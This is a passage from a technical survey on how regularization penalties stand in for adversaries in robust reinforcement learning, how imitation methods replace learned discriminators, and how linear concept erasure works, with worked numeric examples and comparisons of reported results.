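Suppose only the rewards are uncertain. In state $s$ the adversary adds a change $\delta(a)$ to the reward of each action, chosen from a set $\mathcal R_s$. The most it can lower the expected reward is

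$$\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal R_s}\ \sum_a-\pi_s(a)\,\delta(a)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the *support function* of the set. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that subtracting this amount in every state gives exactly the policy's robust value. The theorem holds for each policy separately, so the set of available policies doesn't have to be convex.

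If $\mathcal R_s$ is a Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$, where $\|\pi_s\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. It is largest when the policy always takes the same action. Take a single state with two actions whose estimated rewards are 1 and 0.9, and a ball of radius 0.5:

| Probabilities of the two actions | Average estimated reward | Penalty | Worst-case value | Rewards the adversary would choose |
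|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.90 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65, 0.55 |
| 4/7, 3/7 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 |

A policy's worst-case value is its average reward minus the penalty, which equals the average under that policy of the rewards the adversary chooses. Always taking the better action is the worst of the three policies because the adversary can use its whole budget to lower that action's reward. The best policy takes the first action with probability 4/7 and has a worst-case value of exactly 0.6, slightly more than the even mix's 0.596.

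Training an ordinary agent on the adversary's final rewards would fail for the same reason as in the game $xy$. Both rewards are 0.6, so every policy earns the same reward. The penalty therefore has to stay in the objective.

The penalty depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. If each reward could instead fall by 0.5 independently of the other, the penalty would be 0.5 for every policy, so always taking the first action would be best, as it is without an adversary. Mixing actions helps in the original example because the adversary must divide a budget among the actions in a state.

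Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, also derived a policy gradient for the ball. This gradient needs only states that the agent visits in the unmodified environment, so a developer can keep an ordinary simulator without generating the worst case. They did not solve the technical problems of extending this argument to uncertain transitions.

### Uncertain transitions also require the value function

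A change in transitions does harm only if it leads to worse states. Sending a robot to a neighboring patch of floor is harmless if both patches are equally good, but very harmful if the neighboring patch is the edge of a staircase. The penalty therefore has to depend on $v$ as well as on $\pi$.

For balls of radius $\alpha_r$ around the rewards and $\alpha_P$ around the transitions in each state, Derman and colleagues obtain

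$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi_s(a)\Big[r_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]-\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\|v\|\big)$$

where $\|v\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of all states. The value now appears in its own penalty, so it has to be found by repeated updates. Each update computes a norm, whereas a direct method solves an optimization problem.

The equation is exact for the set it describes, but that set gives the adversary too much freedom, because the altered "probabilities" don't have to add up to one. Suppose an environment has two states worth 10 and 8 and one action, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha_P=0.05$. The transition penalty is $0.9\times0.05\times12.8\approx0.58$. A real change in probabilities must take as much from one state as it gives to the other, so within the same ball it can shift at most about 0.035, which lowers the value by only 0.06.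 For genuine probabilities, the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the harm, and here that bound is about nine times too high. Derman and colleagues note that other researchers have added the missing condition and obtained less conservative policies, but with more computation.

The convergence proof also requires $\alpha_P$ to meet two conditions. First, $\alpha_P$ must be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of states. With 100 states, this is about 0.011 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.001 for $\gamma=0.99$. Other norms weaken or remove the dependence on the number of states. Second, $\alpha_P$ may not exceed a minimum over pairs of nonnegative unit vectors. Derman and colleagues found this minimum hard to interpret, but it equals the smallest transition probability out of the state, so the condition keeps altered probabilities from becoming negative. In a grid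 world, an agent can't jump to a distant square, so the smallest probability is zero and no positive $\alpha_P$ meets the condition. The updates may still work there, but the optimality proof doesn't cover them.

### Speed and performance

Derman and colleagues timed ordinary learning, learning with both penalties, and a method that solves the robust problem at every update. They ran the timings in a 25-square maze and on a task in which a small neural network learned to balance a pole on a cart.

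| Task | Ordinary | With penalties | Robust problem solved directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate one policy in the maze | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Find the best policy in the maze | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |
| Update the pole-balancing network once | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

In the maze, the penalties and the direct method gave the same value for the policy, as the theorem predicts. The penalties were much faster, but the direct method used a general-purpose solver. Specialized solvers exist for some sets, and their updates take only a logarithmic factor more computation than ordinary ones. The penalties' speed advantage over those solvers would be much smaller.

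Derman and colleagues trained the networks on three standard control tasks, then changed physical properties such as mass and gravity. The penalized networks did about as well as those trained with the direct method. Both usually held up better than ordinary networks, although all three did about equally well when the mass of the pole changed. Results were similar when the physics changed abruptly at the twentieth step of an episode.

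These tests are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Derman and colleagues used uncertainty sets that factor by action as well as by state, with the same radius everywhere, so the penalty is $\alpha_r+\gamma\alpha_P\|v\|$ for every action in every state. In a task that never ends, subtracting the same amount at every step can't change which policy is best. In a task that ends, it acts as a fixed penalty per step and rewards finishing early. The radius for the networks was also only 0.0001. The improvement may therefore come more from how the penalty affected training than from protection against uncertain physics. A more informative test would give larger radii to the states where the simulator is least reliable, or use one uncertainty budget per state, shared across actions, which does reward mixing actions.

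The network version also estimates $\|v\|$ from a batch of stored states, because there are too many states to list. The theorem doesn't cover that estimate, so with neural networks the method is a surrogate for the robust objective.

### When changes in different states are linked

Many real errors affect all states together. A robot that is heavier than expected is heavier in every state, and a reward model that overrates speed probably does so in most situations. A rectangular set can't represent this link between states, so it lets the adversary choose the worst error for every state independently.

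Suppose an agent visits 100 states equally often and has one action in each. An adversary with a single budget of 0.5, measured as the Euclidean length of all its reward changes together, can lower the average reward by only 0.05. With a budget of 0.5 in every state, it can lower the average by 0.5. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proved that the usual state-by-state method solves the problem with separate budgets even when given the one with a single budget. The method silently replaces a linked set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

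For rewards, Gadot and colleagues found an exact alternative with the penalty $\alpha\|d\|$, where $d$ lists the policy's state-action frequencies. This penalty favors policies that spread their visits over many states and actions, whereas $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$ only spreads choices within a state. Changing the policy in one state alters the frequencies in others, so the policy can't be improved one state at a time. They use gradient steps and prove that the distance from the best robust value shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. The proof covers small tabular problems and most norms, including the Euclidean one.

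In one experiment, Gadot and colleagues trained policies on estimated rewards and tested each on 1,000 sets of rewards with correlated errors. In the worst 5% of cases, the policy with the linked penalty did better than the one with a penalty for each state, and a badly chosen radius hurt it less. They also trained a simulated car and a four-legged robot with a penalized region that could move at test time. When the region moved far, their method beat both ordinary training and training on randomly varied rewards. It also beat ordinary training when the region hadn't moved, which protection against a worst case can't explain. They suggest that regularization may improve average performance too.

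Linked changes to transitions are harder to handle. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) splits a linked set into a union of rectangular sets, solves the inner problem in each, and then searches across them for the worst case. This gives a way to evaluate a fixed policy, which was previously an unresolved problem, according to the paper.

### What entropy and KL penalties already guarantee

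Developers often add penalties for reasons other than robustness, such as encouraging exploration or keeping a language model near its reference policy. These penalties also correspond to adversaries, but their guarantees differ in strength.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) gives the most general result. For any convex penalty on the state-action frequencies, the best penalized score exactly equals the value of a game in which an adversary picks the reward and is penalized for moving away from the original one. The penalized policy is also optimal for the reward the adversary chooses. The penalty on the policy determines the penalty on the adversary, so a developer who starts from a convenient penalty has to work out which errors it covers.

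Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked this out for the KL penalty. If its weight is $\beta$, the adversary may lower the reward of each action by $\Delta(a)$ as long as, in every state,

$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le1$$

The policy's expected reward under any such change is at least its penalized score under the original reward. The earlier example had two equally likely answers with rewards 1 and 0, $\beta=1$, and no safety constraint. The best penalized policy gave the first answer 73% of the time and had a penalized score of 0.62. The worst allowed change lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both become 0.62.

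The adversary can't lower one reward without raising another. If the first reward fell to 0.62 and the second stayed at 0, the policy would earn only 0.45. This is less than the guaranteed 0.62, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the change violates the constraint. A KL penalty therefore doesn't protect a policy against a reward model that overrates one kind of answer without underrating another.

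*Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning adds a bonus for spreading out the policy's choices. With a fixed set of actions, this bonus differs from a KL penalty toward an even mix only by a constant, so it produces the same policy, but it appears to give a different guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case reward for plain entropy is never lower than the original, so taken literally the policy is robust only to reward increases. In the example above, both rewards would become 1.31. Accounting for the constant gives the more useful KL guarantee.

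Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved an exact equality for uncertain rewards, with a set that depends on which states the policy visits. For uncertain transitions they proved only a lower bound. To be robust for a positive reward $r$ over $T$ steps, the agent has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r+\text{entropy of the next state}$$

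The logarithm makes the agent avoid risk, since earning 1 or 100 with equal probability counts the same as earning 10 every time. A high score on $\bar r$ guarantees a minimum score on $r$, including the entropy bonus, for all transition probabilities in a certain set. The set grows with the policy's entropy. But computing the last term of $\bar r$ requires knowing how random the environment is in each state, unless it is equally random everywhere. The set is also unusual, and Eysenbach and Levine don't know whether their guarantee extends to the sets other researchers use.

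The earlier paper *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of rewards, maximum-entropy learning finds the robust policy when its reward is the logarithm of that policy's own action probabilities. Obtaining this reward requires solving the robust problem first, so the result doesn't remove the adversary.

### Learned adversaries

Work that followed Pinto and colleagues' 2017 method, including the 2023 and 2026 papers mentioned earlier, kept the two-player game and changed how the players are trained.

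Eysenbach and Levine made the most direct comparison between a penalty and an adversary. They tested maximum-entropy learning alongside two methods from 2019 that train against an adversary, using robots whose masses differed from those in training. With a large enough entropy bonus, maximum-entropy learning did at least as well as both. In another test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole while a search procedure looked for the worst position of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 to 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy policy kept working, and at larger distances neither did. These are good results for such a simple method, but they come from a few simulated tasks and don't include newer adversarial methods.

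Replacing Pinto and colleagues' adversary would require a different penalty. Their adversary picks a new force at every step, so its options do factor by state, but a limit on force isn't a ball around transition probabilities. If the force is small and the value of the next state changes by $w$ per unit of force, the worst force up to $F$ lowers the value by about $\gamma F|w|$. This is the simple robot formula again, except that $w$ now comes from the value function. The formula can fail when a robot is perfectly balanced, because $w$ is then zero and the predicted loss is zero, even though a push in either direction would topple the robot. A learned adversary could find such a push, but isn't guaranteed to.

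### Threats the penalty leaves out

The penalties cover changes to rewards and transitions. Derman and colleagues say their work does not cover altered observations, altered actions or delays.

Other agents fit the framework only if the uncertainty set contains everything they might do. Another driver affects what happens after each of a car's actions, so a set of transitions could in principle describe that driver. But a set large enough to be safe would include drivers who swerve into the car at every opportunity, and the best policy might then be to stay parked. An agent's goals also link its behavior across situations, and a rectangular set leaves out that link. If the other agent learns, its future behavior may fall outside a set built from its past behavior.

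An adversary can also alter the agent's observations, for example by changing a few pixels in a camera image, so that the agent acts on false information even though the environment works normally. One defense, the *state-adversarial MDP*, uses a penalty to counter this. For each state, it looks for the allowed change in the observation that most favors another action over the agent's preferred one, and training reduces that action's advantage. This requires solving or bounding a small optimization problem, but not training a second learner.

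That penalty can make the agent's value estimates for its other actions less accurate. *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) gives a simple environment in which the penalized loss is lower for wrong estimates than for the true ones. The wrong estimates overrate the best action and put the others in the wrong order. The penalty compares only the best action with its closest rival, so inflating the best action's value lowers the penalty whether or not the value is correct. The example proves only that this can happen, but a related method called RADIAL showed the same pattern in video games. In RoadRunner, an ordinary agent lost relatively little when forced to take its second-ranked action, while the RADIAL agent's score fell dramatically. This would matter wherever a safety filter can block the agent's first choice and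 make it fall back on its second.

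## Imitation and GAN-style oversight: doing without a learned discriminator

In robust reinforcement learning, the developer specifies what the adversary may change, and a formula sometimes gives the worst change. A formula also gives the best discriminator, but it requires the probability of every output under the desired behavior, which the developer doesn't know. The replacements for a learned discriminator differ mainly in how they work around not knowing these probabilities.

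### The best discriminator

Let $p$ be the distribution of real data and $q$ the distribution of the generator's outputs. The discriminator assigns each output $x$ a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. In the original game, the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes

$$V=\mathbb E_{p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

If $D$ may take any value at each $x$, we can solve for each value separately. One output contributes $p\log D+q\log(1-D)$, whose slope in $D$ is $p/D-q/(1-D)$. The slope is zero at

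$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Take two possible outputs, with $p=(0.8,\,0.2)$ and $q=(0.5,\,0.5)$. The best discriminator gives the first output $0.8/1.3\approx0.615$ and the second $0.2/0.7\approx0.286$. Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ leaves an objective without a discriminator:

$$V^*=-\log4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

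Here $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$, and JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and $\log2\approx0.693$ when they don't overlap. In the example, $m=(0.65,\,0.35)$, the two KL divergences are 0.054 and 0.047, and JS is about 0.051 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that $V^*$ reaches its minimum, $-\log4$, only when $q=p$.

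### Why the formula is not a training loss

Nobody knows $p(x)$ for photographs or for good answers. Developers have only samples, and the formula works poorly on them. A set of 1,000 real photographs and a set of 1,000 generated ones will probably have no image in common, so the best discriminator on those samples is always right, and the estimated divergence is $\log2$ however good the generator is. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) proves that even with unlimited data, the best discriminator can be constant at 1 on real data and at 0 on generated data, which gives the generator no direction to improve in.

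Real discriminators avoid this partly because they are imperfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the ideal result with actual training, which replaces the expectations with averages over small batches and restricts both players to neural networks with a fixed architecture.

Freezing a good discriminator doesn't give a usable loss either. In the example, the generator does best against the frozen values 0.615 and 0.286 by always producing the first output. The JS computed from those values is then −0.104, although a divergence can't be negative, and the true divergence has risen from 0.051 to 0.075. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that any discriminator other than the best one gives only a lower bound on the divergence, so lowering that bound may move the generator in the wrong direction.

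Language models have a simpler option because they assign a probability to every text, which a GAN's generator typically doesn't. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ equals $\mathbb E_p[\log p]-\mathbb E_p[\log q]$, and the model affects only the second term. A developer can therefore minimize the divergence by raising the average log-probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and its ideal solution is also $q=p$.

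The two objectives give different results when the model can't match the demonstrations exactly. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ spreads probability over everything in the demonstrations, and sometimes over undemonstrated regions between them. Minimizing the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, avoids outputs unlike the demonstrations but may lose variety. The reverse divergence is often safer, but its formula contains $p$ again.

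### From outputs to behavior

Supervised imitation of actions, or *behavioral cloning*, has another weakness. If a robot has a 1% chance per step of leaving the demonstrated path, it has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps, and the demonstrations may not show how to get back.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) compares state-action frequencies, which reflect the states that the policy's own actions lead to. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the expert does better than any other policy and then trains a policy on that reward. The possible frequencies form a compact convex set, so a minimax theorem allows the order of optimization over policies and rewards to be swapped. If the reward may be any function, this minimax game is equivalent to finding the most random policy whose frequencies equal the expert's. The rewards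 are the Lagrange multipliers on those equality constraints.

Exact matching would be a mistake with limited data because it forbids every action that the expert didn't demonstrate. GAIL adds a penalty on the reward function, chosen so that the game minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's state-action frequencies, minus an optional entropy bonus. In practice, it trains a discriminator on state-action pairs and uses the discriminator's output as the reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still gives this derivation and bases the exchange on an unrestricted class of reward functions, which a network of fixed size doesn't provide.

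GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated robots. On a humanoid, it matched the expert, while behavioral cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's performance. But behavioral cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task, and GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert on the true reward.

### A discriminator built from the policy

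Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, removed the reinforcement learning step. Their discriminator has no free output of its own. It computes

$$D(\tau)=\frac{\tilde\pi(\tau)}{\tilde\pi(\tau)+\pi_G(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\pi_G$ is the policy that generated the current samples, and $\tilde\pi$ is a new policy that training can adjust. Each policy's term is the product of its action probabilities along the trajectory. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both policies' trajectory probabilities, so they cancel.

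This expression has the same form as the best discriminator, so the classifier is optimal exactly when $\tilde\pi$ gives trajectories the expert's probabilities. In the two-output example, the best discriminator assigns 0.615 to the first output. Solving $a/(a+0.5)=0.615$ gives $a=0.8$, the correct probability. Training the discriminator has already produced the best generator, so the developer copies $\tilde\pi$ into $\pi_G$ and collects new samples.

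The ideal solution is the same whatever $\pi_G$ is, so updating $\pi_G$ doesn't shift the solution and cause the two steps to cycle. The method still alternates because one round of training with limited data doesn't reach that solution. The method also requires policies whose probabilities are easy to compute.

Long trajectories cause trouble because small differences between the two policies add up. If their log-probabilities differ by 0.01 per step, they differ by 10 after 1,000 steps, which puts $D$ within 0.00005 of 0 or 1. Barde and colleagues found that the full-trajectory version learned poorly on simulated robots, partly because each update required several complete episodes. A version that classifies single steps did well on all the robots, although it assumes that expert and learner visit states equally often, which is false until they behave alike.

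On simpler tasks with 10 demonstrations, the new method reached expert performance and stayed there, while GAIL and a variant called AIRL sometimes improved and then got worse. Stability matters in imitation because a developer without a reward can't easily tell when to stop training. On the simulated robots, GAIL was inconsistent even after extensive tuning. But plain behavioral cloning also beat GAIL in a bomb-laying game, so some of these results may reflect GAIL's weakness more than the merits of the new discriminator.

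### A bound that both steps improve

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, kept a learned discriminator but changed how the policy uses it. The best discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is $\log(p/q)$. GAN-style training can use this score as a reward, but the score is correct only for the policy that produced the samples, so a large update can overshoot, as in the frozen example.

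They add a penalty for moving away from that policy. Let $d_\pi$ and $d_E$ be the state-action frequencies of the new policy and the expert, and $d_{\text{old}}$ those of the policy that trained the discriminator. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_E)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{d_\pi}\!\Big[\log\frac{d_{\text{old}}}{d_E}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

where the last term compares the two policies' whole trajectories. The two sides are equal when $\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}$, so any policy that lowers the right-hand side also lowers the true divergence, whatever the size of the step. Retraining the discriminator makes the bound tight again at the new policy.

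In the example, the policy's best response to a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of weight 1 is proportional to $q\,e^{r}$, as in preference training. With $r=\log(p/q)$, this equals $q\cdot p/q=p$, so the policy reaches $(0.8,\,0.2)$ in one step. Without the penalty, it goes to $(1,\,0)$.

The method still has two learners, but they are no longer adversaries, because each round lowers the same divergence. Gradient descent-ascent generally has no quantity that improves steadily like this. The proof assumes a perfect discriminator and guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement.

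Arenz and Neumann compared one version of their method with ValueDICE, an adversarial method, on four simulated robots. On one robot, their method worked best with 10,000 policy updates and 1,000 value-function updates per round, compared with one and five for ValueDICE. Their method scored higher overall, but they caution against reading this as a practical advantage, since neither method used regularization. Both methods also started from a cloned policy. With the same settings but a random initial policy, their method failed to learn because the policy's data barely overlapped with the expert's.

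### One function for both reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the same idea as direct preference optimization: if the policy is a best response to the reward, one function can represent both. Their function is $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterward, including a bonus for entropy. It determines

$$\pi_Q(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

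Substituting both into the imitation game leaves a single maximization over $Q$:

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi(r(s,a))\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}[V(s_0)]$$

where $s_0$ is a starting state and $\phi$ is a concave function that sets the penalty on rewards. The objective is concave in $Q$ and has a unique maximum, which gives the same policy and reward as the game. As usual, the proof covers tables of values, not network weights.

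In a one-step task, $\gamma=0$, so $r=Q$. If $\phi(r)=r$, the objective becomes $\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[Q]-V$, which is the average log-probability of the expert's actions. So without a reward penalty, IQ-Learn is behavioral cloning in one-step tasks. In the example, it gives the first output probability 0.8. With $\phi(r)=r-r^2/2$, the probability is about 0.68, because the penalty limits how strongly the reward can oppose the entropy bonus. In longer tasks, IQ-Learn links the steps through the values of later states, which cloning doesn't do.

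Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on five simulated robots, with one demonstration for each. It reached 93% to 100% of the expert's score, compared with 4% to 92% for GAIL. GAIL scored 4% on a humanoid, although it had matched the expert on this kind of task in its original experiments, so the baseline depends heavily on the data and implementation. On three Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn reached or approached expert level, while GAIL was close to random after a million steps.

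The robot results come from a version with a second network that approximates $\pi_Q$, because the sum over actions in $V$ is impractical for continuous actions. Training this version raises the objective in $Q$ and lowers it in the policy, as in a game, although the policy has a known target. The Atari version needs only $Q$. A language model could in principle also do without the second network, because it chooses from a finite list of tokens at each step.

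### Fixed features and kernels

All the methods so far can in principle detect any difference between the policy and the expert. A developer can also choose in advance which differences count. Suppose the discriminator may use only a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights $w$ of length at most 1. If $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ are the average features of the policy and the expert, then

$$\max_{\|w\|\le1}\ w\cdot(\mu_\pi-\mu_E)=\|\mu_\pi-\mu_E\|$$

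Minimizing the distance between the averages is exactly equivalent to playing the game against this limited discriminator. But the policy can match the averages without matching the behavior. If half of the demonstrated answers have 50 words and half have 150, a policy that always writes 100 words matches the average length. In GAIL's experiments, two feature-matching methods did well on simple tasks, but on a four-legged robot they consistently did worse than random actions.

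A *kernel* is a fixed measure of similarity between two samples. Using one allows a much larger set of discriminator functions while still giving a formula for the best one. The reward for a sample is its average similarity to the expert's samples minus its average similarity to the policy's own. If similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise, the rewards in the two-output example are 0.3 and −0.3. The rewards change as the policy changes, but recomputing them only requires taking averages. With a suitable kernel, the distance is zero only if the expert's and the policy's distributions are the same.

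That guarantee doesn't make every kernel informative. Under the identical-or-not kernel, two long texts almost never match, so nearly all the similarities are zero and the policy learns nothing. A useful kernel for text has to treat some different texts as similar, so choosing one again means choosing which differences between texts matter.

### What a 2021 comparison found

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared seven methods on four simulated robots. Each method that needed reinforcement learning used the same algorithm for it, and each method had 20 trials for tuning its settings. Two of the methods, RED and DRIL, build a reward from the demonstrations once and then freeze it. RED measures how familiar a state-action pair is, and DRIL measures how much several cloned policies agree. FAIRL is another adversarial variant. The table shows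 average scores over five runs:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Behavioral cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| Kernel matching | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

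Kernel matching did best overall, though cloning did best on two of the four robots. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommended trying non-adversarial methods first. It is less clear whether the adversary was to blame, since both frozen rewards also failed badly on HalfCheetah. AIRL, which counts as adversarial here but is non-adversarial by Arenz and Neumann's analysis, did no better than the others.

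The shared reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak. Even when trained on the true reward, it scored only 536 on Walker2D, less than half the demonstrations' score. The tuning also used the true reward, which developers who need imitation usually don't have. Kernel matching used about 14.5 gigabytes of memory to GAIL's 0.6 because it compares every policy sample with every expert sample. The comparison didn't include the methods of Barde, Arenz or Garg and their colleagues.

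### Self-play against demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), builds the discriminator from a language model's own probabilities. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to a prompt that already has a demonstrated answer $y$. The next model minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right)$$

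This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the winner, the model's own answer as the loser and the current model as the reference policy. It needs no preference labels and no second network.

Given one demonstrated and one generated answer in unknown order, the best test compares their values of $\log(p/\pi_t)$. The loss is therefore lowest when $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ equals $\log(p/\pi_t)$ up to a constant, which gives

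$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$ the next model matches the demonstrations immediately. Other values give different paths. In the two-output example, the probability of the first output should become 0.8:

| $\lambda$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
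| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Each round minimizes a fixed loss, but for any $\lambda$ below ½ the optima swing more and more widely from round to round. Real training takes a limited number of steps per round, so it usually stops well short of these optima. Even so, a falling loss within each round doesn't show that the rounds are converging.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. After the first round, SPIN did about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new examples, and after the second it did better on most of the benchmarks. In theory, supervised fine-tuning has the same ideal solution, so the gain must come from how a limited model learns, plausibly because SPIN lowers the probability of the model's own mistakes, which never appear in the demonstrations.

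### Discriminators as rewards where no checker exists

Some recent work on language models has gone back to a learned discriminator. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* uses it as the reward, while *Right in the Right Way* uses it for qualities that a correctness check misses. The replacements are harder to apply when a model reasons before it answers. The demonstrations often contain only final answers, so the model's probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers, SPIN, and Barde and colleagues' discriminator all need that probability, whereas a separate discriminator can take the answer directly as input.

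Arulkumaran and Lillrank point out that the reward $\log D$ is always negative, which favors ending an episode early, while $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive and favors continuing. If a developer applied $\log D$ to every token, 100 tokens with $D=\tfrac12$ would receive a total reward of about $-69$ and 10 tokens about $-7$, so the model would learn to write short answers. The difference $\log D-\log(1-D)$ is zero at $D=\tfrac12$ and avoids this bias, as does scoring each complete answer once.

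A discriminator is also hard to reuse. When imitation succeeds, the best discriminator outputs ½ for everything, so as a reward it no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Arenz and Neumann's reward includes the old policy's log-probabilities and remains informative after convergence.

A learned discriminator can find differences that nobody listed, whereas a linear probe for one named concept in a model's internal representations has a much narrower task. For example, a discriminator could detect that a model invents citations even if the developer had measured only length, tone and vocabulary. But it can also pick up differences that don't matter. If the human answers contain more typos than the model's, the discriminator will reward typos. It may also memorize the demonstrations when there are few of them, and Barde and colleagues needed a gradient penalty to keep GAIL's discriminator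 from overfitting.

A developer who trains with a fixed objective can still use a learned discriminator as a test. After training the model, the developer trains a new discriminator to separate demonstrations from the model's outputs, then measures its accuracy on examples it hasn't seen. In the two-output example, the best possible accuracy is 65%. An accuracy clearly above 50% shows that a difference exists, and the examples the discriminator classifies most confidently may show what it is. If the accuracy is 50%, a better discriminator might still find a difference, because a discriminator gives only a lower bound on the divergence.

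## Removing a concept from a model's representations: a game with a closed-form answer

A discriminator that can compute any function is hard to replace, because the best one depends on unknown probabilities. If it can compute only a weighted sum, only averages matter, as in imitation with fixed features. *Concept erasure* uses this to remove a named concept from a model's internals.

A language model turns each text into a *representation*, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from this vector. Given the representation of a short biography, for example, a probe can usually tell the person's gender. An eraser edits the vectors so that probes fail, ideally without disturbing anything else. Anyone can train a new probe on the edited vectors, so the eraser has to do well against the best response to its edit:

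$$\max_{P}\ \min_{w,b}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(z,\ b+w\cdot Px)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the representation, $z$ is the label (1 or 0), $P$ is the eraser's matrix, and $\ell$ is the loss of a probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$.

### Training the eraser against a probe

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) limited the eraser to orthogonal projections, which delete a chosen number of directions. For a linear regression probe with squared error, they solved the game exactly, and the solution is to delete the one direction given by the covariance between $x$ and $z$. For logistic regression, the usual probe for a yes-or-no concept, they found no formula, so they trained the two players with alternating gradient steps.

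The average of two projections usually isn't a projection, so the set the eraser chooses from isn't convex. The method, R-LACE, therefore lets the eraser choose any matrix in the *Fantope*, the smallest convex set that contains the projections, and then rounds the result to a projection.

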